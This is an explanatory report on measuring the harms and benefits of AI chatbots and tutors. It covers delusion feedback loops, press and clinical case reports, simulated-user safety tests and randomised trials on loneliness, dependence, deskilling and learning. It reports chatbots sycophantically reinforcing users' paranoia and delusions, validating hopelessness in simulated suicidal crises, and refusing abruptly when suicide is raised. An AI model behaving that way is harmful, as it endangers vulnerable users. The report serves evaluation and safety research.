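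After release, the insurer can score conversations from members who agree to share them. Two clinicians should rate the conversations that the judge model flags and a random sample of the rest, each with and without the member's history. If most of the dangerous replies involve facts already in the member's record, the developer can make the assistant check for a few of them, such as pregnancy or blood thinners, before it answers. This reduces privacy, because someone has to store and read the health details. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire after a time or remain under the user's control.

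## Assessing harms that build up over time

Some harms build up over many replies, none of which a clinician would mark as dangerous. For example, the man with the sore calf might grow anxious from asking about every ache. To find such harms, an assessor has to follow people for weeks or months, see whether they change, and then work out whether the assistant caused the change.

Research on these harms is recent and uneven. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles. Of these, 36 dealt with emotional dependence, 29 with people who used chatbots for mental-health support, 15 with over-reliance on chatbots for thinking and study, and only seven with delusions and psychosis. The other 32 were general discussions without data.

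### How each harm could develop

The best-developed account of delusions is a feedback loop between an agreeable chatbot and a user's beliefs. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, named it after a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The loop has five steps:

1. During training, people rate a chatbot's answers, and they tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The chatbot becomes sycophantic, or too ready to agree.
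2. A user mentions a suspicion, such as that her colleagues are plotting against her, and the chatbot treats it as reasonable.
3. She takes the fluent, confident reply for an independent opinion. She becomes more certain and writes more about the plot.
4. The chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so her growing certainty pushes later replies in the same direction.
5. She comes to prefer the chatbot to friends who would have questioned the idea, and fewer people correct her.

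Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be higher for isolated people and for people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence. To test the loop, they had two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other for ten turns, one as a worker with some degree of paranoia and the other as a chatbot. Across 300 conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is evidence that a chatbot can become more paranoid in response to a paranoid user, but no humans took part, so the study didn't test whether the chatbot's replies would make a person more paranoid.

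Distress can worsen in a similar way without any delusion. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes loops in which support that would help most people reinforces what keeps a particular person ill. For example, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks whether the stove is off may feel better after a reassuring answer, but the relief makes it harder to learn to live with the doubt, and they ask again.

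Emotional dependence may develop when a person keeps wanting something even as they like it less, as happens in addiction. On this account, a person enjoys a warm and attentive chatbot at first. The enjoyment fades with repetition, but they still seek out the chatbot and miss it when it is gone.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong output or delegating a decision one should have made oneself, which can happen on a single occasion. Over-dependence is a lasting habit of using the assistant in place of one's own judgement, and it can develop even if every answer is right. Skills then fade through lack of practice, and autonomy weakens as the person makes fewer choices alone. A person who has lost a skill is also worse at spotting the assistant's mistakes, so over-dependence can lead to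 more over-reliance.

### Press reports and clinical records

The best-known evidence comes from news stories. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

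*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) draws on 71 articles about 36 such cases. It reports suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 (57.4%). Since there were only 36 cases, the 61 must be articles, so a death covered by ten newspapers would count ten times. The search terms included "suicide" and "psychosis", which also favours the worst outcomes. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61, and only one drew on police or medical documents. Like other incident reports, these articles can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

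Clinical records are better evidence because a professional has examined the patient. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's team at Aarhus University searched the notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers judged each note independently, settled their disagreements, and concluded that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and an eating disorder for five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as for company when they were lonely.

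The rate of harm among users can't be calculated directly, because nobody recorded how many patients used a chatbot. Dividing the 38 cases by all 53,974 patients gives 0.07%, but that total includes patients who never used one. Dividing by the 126 patients whose chatbot use a clinician recorded gives 30%, but that leaves out users whose notes didn't mention it. If one in five patients used a chatbot, the rate would be about 0.35%. The count of 38 is also probably too low, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. The number of notes rose over time, but so did chatbot use, so the increase may not mean that the rate of harm rose.

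In *New research*, Aarhus University's press statement about the study, Østergaard argued that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Doctors can reasonably pass this on to such patients as a precaution. But the claim goes beyond what the records show about cause, since the team acknowledges in its paper that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect.

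### Coincidence and background rates

Even if all 38 descriptions are accurate, the chatbot may have caused few or none of the problems. People who are lonely or frightened look for someone to talk to, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Illness can also change how people use a chatbot. Someone becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, and may therefore send thousands of messages.

The cause of harm in an individual case is often hard to determine. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a slight fever and had spent a week with cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions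 were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians judged that the chatbot was one of several factors and not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a description of timing because it is not an established diagnosis and case reports cannot show that the chatbot caused or worsened the illness.

Coincidence alone would produce many tragic cases. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to Dohnány and colleagues. At the global rate, about 63,000 of those users would die by suicide in a year, or 1,200 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many would have used it shortly before they died, and some would have told it how they felt.

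A news story about one such death therefore does not prove that ChatGPT caused it. But the background rate doesn't show that the product is harmless, because 36 cases in the press are compatible with ChatGPT either raising or lowering its users' risk. A 5% increase would mean about 3,150 extra deaths a year, and a 5% decrease would mean about 3,150 fewer. The background rate also doesn't show what happened in a particular case, where the chat log may contain a reply that made things worse.

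OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts, according to Diel and colleagues. This estimate is useful for deciding how many people a crisis safeguard has to serve. To learn whether ChatGPT adds to the distress, we would need the rate among similar people who do not use it. If that rate were 0.12%, the excess among 700 million users would be 210,000 people, and part of that excess could still come from distressed people seeking out ChatGPT. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's classifiers, which outsiders have not checked. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce two-thirds of the 0.15%.

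### Simulated conversations

No ethics board would let researchers assign people with psychosis to a chatbot that might reinforce their delusions. Simulation lets testers study the chatbot's responses without putting anyone at risk.

In SIM-VAIL, a test that Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues built, one language model plays a vulnerable user, a second is the chatbot under test, and a third scores each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The researchers combined five conditions, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine models, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

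Higher scores are worse, and scores rose as conversations went on, fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Simulated users without a mental illness received less concerning replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok-4 had the worst. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

Part of the rise over time may come from the method, because the simulated user was instructed to steer the chatbot towards a failure. Another experiment gives better evidence that the chatbot's own replies contribute. The researchers replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than those in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. A developer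 could therefore reduce later risk by replacing the first bad reply.

The judge model's scores correlated with clinicians' ratings at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 correlation between two clinicians. The judge is about as reliable as a clinician, but clinicians disagree so much about single replies that small differences between products mean little. The researchers also accessed the models through developer interfaces, not as consumer products.

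Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the products that the public uses. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body. Their test, MIRROR-Eval, has a language model play six fictional people in a suicidal crisis, at the stages of suicidal thoughts and planning. Each of the 960 conversations ran for 20 turns. A judge model then counted harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that life was hopeless or taking the place of professional care.

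| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0% to 92.5% |

Replika and Character.AI offer AI companions, while the others are general assistants. Even the two safest products showed at least one harmful behaviour in almost half of their conversations. Grok 4.3 recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations and still did badly, so a test that checks only whether an assistant recognises danger would miss most of Grok's failures.

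The six outside experts in this study reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, which is a weaker check than comparing their own labels with the judge's. One reply could also count as several harmful behaviours. These problems probably do not explain a gap as wide as 10% to 90%. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, at 12 and 20 conversations out of 120, could be chance.

Morrin and colleagues point out that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, so a test of ten or twenty turns is still short. They cite a 40-turn test by OpenAI in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew longer, while the October version held steadier. They also warn against treating a refusal as the safe ending. A chatbot that stops talking when someone mentions suicide may resemble a therapist who walks out of the room,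 and abrupt endings in psychotherapy are associated with worse outcomes.

Their more basic objection is that a transcript does not reveal a person's state of mind. A calm person and someone close to a crisis can write much the same words, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

### Trials lasting several weeks

Randomised trials offer the strongest evidence on cause, but only for what the researchers randomise. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voice styles, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

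The most widely repeated finding is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but participants chose how long to talk, so this does not show that longer use caused the differences. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but this does not account for changes during the study. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the cause could have been ChatGPT or the season. The random assignment of topics does support a narrower result, that being assigned personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on ChatGPT than choosing topics freely.

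In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either their own lives or politics.

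At first, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a friendly version felt an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The moderately friendly version had the strongest effects, and typical models released in 2025 were closer to it than to any extreme.

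The researchers then found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with friendly versions than with cold ones, or about one more person in every 23. Among people who also discussed their emotions, the increase was about 9 percentage points, or one more person in every 11. The 23 and 11 are called "numbers needed to harm", but "harm" is a strong word for a pattern that comes from participants' ratings and is not a diagnosis. The friendly versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. After a month, people who talked about their emotions had slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This seems to be because the political conversations helped, although that explanation relies on a comparison with a separate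 group that the researchers did not randomise.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a smaller trial in which 183 participants either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. It tested the prediction that people who crave company see a chatbot as more human, and that the chatbot then has more influence on their relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but the predicted pattern did appear among its users. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

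These trials gave people a few minutes of conversation a day, which might have little effect on someone who already uses AI for hours. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and blocked more than thirty AI assistants in their browsers. Half lost access for two weeks and the rest for one day.

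The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some described asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Their mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change. Two weeks after access returned, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

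This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use of an assistant can displace human contact, but the effect is small and there are several reasons to be cautious about it. Participants knew which group they were in, and they reported their own loneliness. The trial also excluded people who were unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week. At the follow-up, 76% of the two-week group responded, compared with 66% of the other group, so the larger figure found then may partly reflect differences in who responded.

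The evidence for longer periods is only observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed closely engaged with their chatbots had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people accounted for much of the link. Chatbot use may have displaced time with other people and so lowered wellbeing, or people who became unhappy may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to the chatbot. The order is unclear because the researchers measured later chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing at the same time.

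The trials measured outcomes such as loneliness, mood and attachment, and none was designed to detect delusions or large enough to reveal very rare harms.

### Lost skills and weaker autonomy

Researchers can measure deskilling more directly than distress, by taking the assistant away and testing what people can still do. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface did 48% better during practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided the lower exam scores. Strictly speaking, these students failed to gain a skill rather than lost one they had.

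The clearest sign of skill loss among professionals comes from a different kind of AI, which highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It is also uncertain whether using a chatbot weakens people's skills in the same way.

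Other evidence is weaker or less direct. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who had written with a language model produced less varied ideas, even after they lost access to the model. Diel and colleagues found that heavy reliance on chatbots is associated with lower cognitive and academic performance, but struggling students may also rely on chatbots more. On autonomy, Zhao and colleagues found that people who had gone two weeks without AI felt more competent and more in control of their lives at the follow-up, by about 0.18 standard deviations on both measures. The difference was not present when the two weeks ended, and the researchers did not test people's actual abilities.

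The larger claim, that assistants will erode thinking in general, still rests on argument. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that it matters little if calculators make people slower at mental arithmetic, because the skill is narrow and calculators are reliable. They argue that language models differ on both counts, since these models can replace writing, judgement and critical reasoning all at once, and still make mistakes that users need those same abilities to catch. The point about mistakes will weaken as models become more accurate, but the point about breadth will not, because someone who can no longer weigh up a decision is worse off whenever the assistant is unavailable or the decision depends on their own values.

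In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI developers and researchers have neglected these risks. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on cognitive and mental health, none of them about deskilling. A keyword search can miss papers, and such studies are more likely to appear in education and medical journals. Still, the result suggests that the people who build assistants seldom test whether users lose skills.

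### Separating cause from coincidence

Several designs could separate an assistant's effects from what would have happened anyway. They differ in cost and in the harms they can detect.

| Design | What it can establish | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed access: half the users start now, half in three months | Whether access changes sleep, loneliness or skill | About 1,570 people per group to detect a change of 0.10 standard deviations; the waiting group may use another assistant |
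| Paid abstention | Whether current users do better without it | $40 per person per week in the trial by Zhao and colleagues; participants know their group |
| Random assignment to versions of the product | Whether a feature, such as agreeableness, causes harm | Little extra per user; needs the developer's cooperation, consent and a rule for stopping early |
| Linking usage records to health records | Whether users have more crises than similar non-users | Years of data and strict privacy controls; users may differ in ways the records miss |
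| Comparing each person's use before a crisis with their use in calmer months | Whether heavier use precedes crises | Inexpensive once the records exist; worsening illness may itself increase use |

Paying participants is affordable when the outcome is common. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper to the MIT trial, reports that participants received $100 each, which comes to about $98,000 for 981 people.

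Rare outcomes are far more expensive to study. Suppose 3 in 10,000 people would go into hospital with psychosis in a year without an assistant, and using one doubled that. A trial would need about 78,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying one group $40 a week to abstain for the year would cost about $163 million. Only a developer with millions of users could run a trial this large at a reasonable cost, by randomly giving some of them a version that agrees less readily. That design is also easier to defend ethically, because it tests a safeguard and gives nobody a more dangerous product than the current one.

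For severe harms, Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their chat transcripts and, with consent, link the transcripts to later events such as hospital admissions. If researchers also recorded how many patients used chatbots without trouble, they would have the denominator that the Danish study lacked. For early signs of harm, Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, then checking how they slept. A company could cheaply add such questions to an ordinary trial.

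To check its limit on poor sleep, the insurer needs to compare members who have the assistant with similar members who do not. It could invite about 3,200 members, give a randomly chosen half access at once while the rest wait, and survey everyone's sleep at the start and after three months. It should also ask both groups which other assistants they use, because a member on the waiting list who talks to ChatGPT every night is a poor comparison. At the end, both groups could judge a few written cases without help, including a swollen calf after a long flight. If the members with the assistant recognised fewer emergencies, the insurer would have found a loss of skill that testing the assistant's own answers could not reveal.

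## Measuring the benefits

The insurer's specification limits the harm its assistant may do but sets no target for benefits. An assistant could stay within every limit and still leave members no better off than a web search would, in which case even a small risk would not be worth taking. The insurer has to show that the assistant helps, with evidence as strong as it would want for a claim that the assistant does harm.

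An apparent benefit needs the same caution as the link between longer ChatGPT use and loneliness. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI maths tutor that a school district in Arizona gave to 6,000 students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But the students who practised more may have been more motivated, and might have done better even without Goblins.

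A randomised trial avoids this problem if researchers compare everyone they offered the assistant, including people who ignored the offer, with everyone they did not offer it to. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Counting only the people who used the assistant would again bias the result towards motivated people. Before the trial, the insurer should also write down the benefit it expects, for example that the share of members who delay urgent care will be at least 2 percentage points lower than with the comparator.

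### Satisfaction, engagement and scores

Satisfaction surveys can make an assistant look more useful than it is, as in the British trial of medical advice, but surveys and usage figures can also miss a real benefit. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), university instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and simulated clients. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, and measured learning mainly with supervised exams taken without AI. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when they analysed whole classes and by 0.32 when they analysed individual students. Course ratings and engagement, such as attendance and homework completion, did not change detectably.

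The wording of a survey also matters. When Li and colleagues asked students in the AI classes about the tools themselves, 16 students said the tools had improved the course for every one who said they had made it worse. However, only 2,019 of 4,898 students answered, and the ordinary course ratings were not as positive.

Test scores are better evidence, but only if people take the test without the assistant. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), Hausman and colleagues studied about 36,000 students in Israel. After ChatGPT appeared, average grades rose by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied on take-home work. The researchers took this as a sign that AI was replacing students' effort, not that students had learned more. Even a real improvement can be brief. In a maths experiment reported in *Making AI Tutoring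 Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found that students who got AI help after a mistake were more likely to get the next attempt right, but the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

A benchmark score is even weaker evidence of a benefit, because it measures the model working alone. In the British trial, people using the models did not match the strong results the models achieved on their own.

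### Advice that people followed without lasting benefit

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice from a general assistant improves people's well-being. Most of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A representative sample of 2,302 UK residents each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, eight of which discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the ninth talked about hobbies. The eight advice groups differed in whether GPT-4o was told to stress safety, whether it was told to suggest concrete actions, and whether it had personal details about the participant.

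About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Giving GPT-4o personal details made people slightly more likely to follow its advice and slightly improved their later well-being, but not beyond the hobby group's.

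People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved at least as much. The explanation may be that people who are ready to make changes tend to feel better anyway. Without the control group, the improvement would have looked like proof that the advice worked.

Because the control group also used GPT-4o, the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. It also tested only one conversation with a model from 2024. Advice that leads someone to see a doctor sooner may be worth having even if it doesn't improve their mood, so an assessor of health or career advice should measure whether it achieved its purpose as well as how it affected well-being.

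The high rate of compliance also matters for safety. Luettgau and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages, and a filter stopped those messages from reaching anyone. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, so a deployer can't count on users to be more careful when an error would do more harm.

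### What people would have had instead

The measured size of a benefit depends on what the assistant is compared with. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot. In the trial, 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder were randomly assigned to use Therabot or join a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among participants with depression had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list, so more than two-fifths of the improvement with Therabot would probably have happened without it.

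A waiting list is a realistic comparison for someone who cannot find a therapist. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), one of the researchers estimated that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Someone who could start seeing a therapist next week needs to know whether Therabot works as well as the therapist, which the trial doesn't show.

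Other results are less encouraging. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a review, combined ten studies and found that depression was 0.40 standard deviations lower with a chatbot. Eight studies of anxiety showed almost no effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that a well-being app improved mindfulness and flourishing over a semester but not depression, anxiety or stress, perhaps because its participants were not ill to begin with. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) found that access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year. Therabot's result therefore doesn't show that therapy chatbots in general are effective, let alone general assistants.

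A trial can show whether a specialised product adds anything to a general one only if it tests both. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. This is the right design, but a trial with about 60 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

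The same medical advice is worth more to someone who can't reach a clinician, but that person is also less protected if the advice is wrong. Suppose 1,000 people with urgent symptoms live in a district without a clinic, and another 1,000 live in a town with a good nurse line. Without the assistant, 200 people in the district and 30 in the town would wait too long to seek care. The assistant wrongly reassures 60 people in each place. A nurse in the town phones everyone the next day and corrects 40 of these errors, but nobody makes these calls in the district.

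The assistant then prevents 140 delays in the district and only ten in the town. But 6% of its users in the district delay care because of an uncorrected error, compared with 2% in the town. The deployer is still responsible for dealing with those 60 errors, even though the benefit in the district is large. Automatically messaging users the next morning to ask whether their symptoms have got worse would be more valuable in the district than in the town.

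### Why three AI tutors had different results

Education has some of the best evidence on benefits, because schools already test what students know. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 gave very different results:

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | Students below grade level in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors |
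| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| AI tutor | Gemini, in lessons led by teachers | Khanmigo, alongside Khan Academy exercises | A study assistant based on GPT-4o |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, some with other maths software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Use | 69% reached 12 hours | Median student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% used it at all |
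| Outcome | Independent maths test | District maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | −0.37 among sections of the same course |

In the Sierra Leone trial reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers introduced each topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a discussion. The average gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 standard deviations, or from the 51st percentile to the 69th. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 students with results from both the first and last tests. If different kinds of students missed a test in the two groups, the estimate could be too high or too low.

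*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy's exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, together in Tennessee, so it could not isolate the tutor's effect. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

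These two results may not conflict, since the Tennessee estimate lies inside the Sierra Leone interval. If the difference is real, one likely reason is that teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around the AI, while students in Tennessee had to decide to ask for help. The comparison groups also differed, since qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, while some students in the Tennessee comparison group already had adaptive maths software.

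The Maryland result is harder to explain. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course and by 0.29 across all courses, though the second estimate was not significant at the 5% level. Recorded participation, such as quizzes and discussion posts, fell by 0.90 standard deviations among sections of the same course. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

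Only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant. If it had harmed only those who used it, and use was similar in the sections compared, each user would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move an average student below the 1st percentile. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) argues that such a large loss from so little use is not credible. It also notes that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students toward an answer instead of giving it.

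Access could have affected students who never opened the assistant, for example if instructors changed how they taught or if the offer encouraged students to use other AI tools. Differences between instructors could also explain the result, because with only 30 of them, a few strict graders in one group could shift the average. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university's provost said the study had no clear findings. The university has put off a wider release, which is reasonable given the evidence. The trial suggests that optional access may not help, but it is weak evidence that using an AI tutor lowers grades.

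AI tutors may help more when teachers shape their use. The positive results from Li and colleagues fit this idea, as does the experience with Goblins, where teachers assigned the problems and half the students did at least two a week. By contrast, LA School Report describes another AI tutoring program whose students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another. None of these researchers randomly varied the teacher's role, so the idea still needs a direct test.

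### Who receives the benefit

An assistant can benefit the person who uses it but not the other people it affects. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI saved teachers time, but their students learned less and felt less motivated. A survey of only the teachers would have shown the benefit and missed the harm to students.

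Time savings also need to be measured with a clock. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 software developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to how they affect speed today. But an employer that asks staff how much time an assistant saves them could still get a badly wrong answer.

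When an assistant does save time, who benefits depends on how that time is used. If it saves a nurse an hour a day, the nurse could go home earlier, the clinic could see more patients, or the employer could hire fewer nurses. Patients benefit directly only if the clinic uses the hour for their care. A drop in requests for help can be good or bad. In Maryland, users of the assistant were more likely to report emailing their instructors less, and an instructor in the trial by Li and colleagues noticed the same thing. This saved instructors work in both trials, but grades fell in one and exam scores rose in the other. The insurer should not count a drop in calls to its nurse line as a benefit to members until it knows whether those who stopped calling still got the care they needed.

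Makers have a reason to choose favourable figures for their own products. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan wrote that the number to "anchor on" from Tennessee was 0.14 standard deviations. That is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation, about twice the average effect of assigning students to the program. Both figures are legitimate, but a school deciding whether to buy the program needs the average, because it can't assume that every student will take part for the whole year.

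The benefit to society also depends on cost and on who gains. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that the Tennessee program cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. At $3,000 for a human tutor, each gain of 0.01 standard deviations costs $100, compared with about $2 for the program. A district that could never afford tutors gains from the program. If a district replaces its tutors with software, taxpayers save money, but the students who had tutors may learn less.

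An assistant that helps students on average can also widen the gap between them. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in a student's starting score. If that pattern is roughly linear, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. A health assistant could have the same problem if members who describe their symptoms well benefit most. The insurer should therefore report benefits separately for the same four groups it uses to report harms.

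### Benefits and losses that appear late

Some benefits take time because people have to learn how to use a new tool. In Tennessee, the gains came mostly in the second year, when students practised more, so a one-year trial would have given a less favourable result. Other benefits fade. Luettgau and colleagues found that the improvement in well-being after a chat about hobbies disappeared within three weeks.

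Losses can also appear after a trial ends. Eight weeks was too short to show whether the students in Sierra Leone would keep their gains or come to depend on Gemini. Li and colleagues observed few classes for a second or third term, so they also could not tell whether the improvement would last. A trial of health advice might show after a month that people decide faster, but miss a gradual loss of their ability to recognise an emergency without help.

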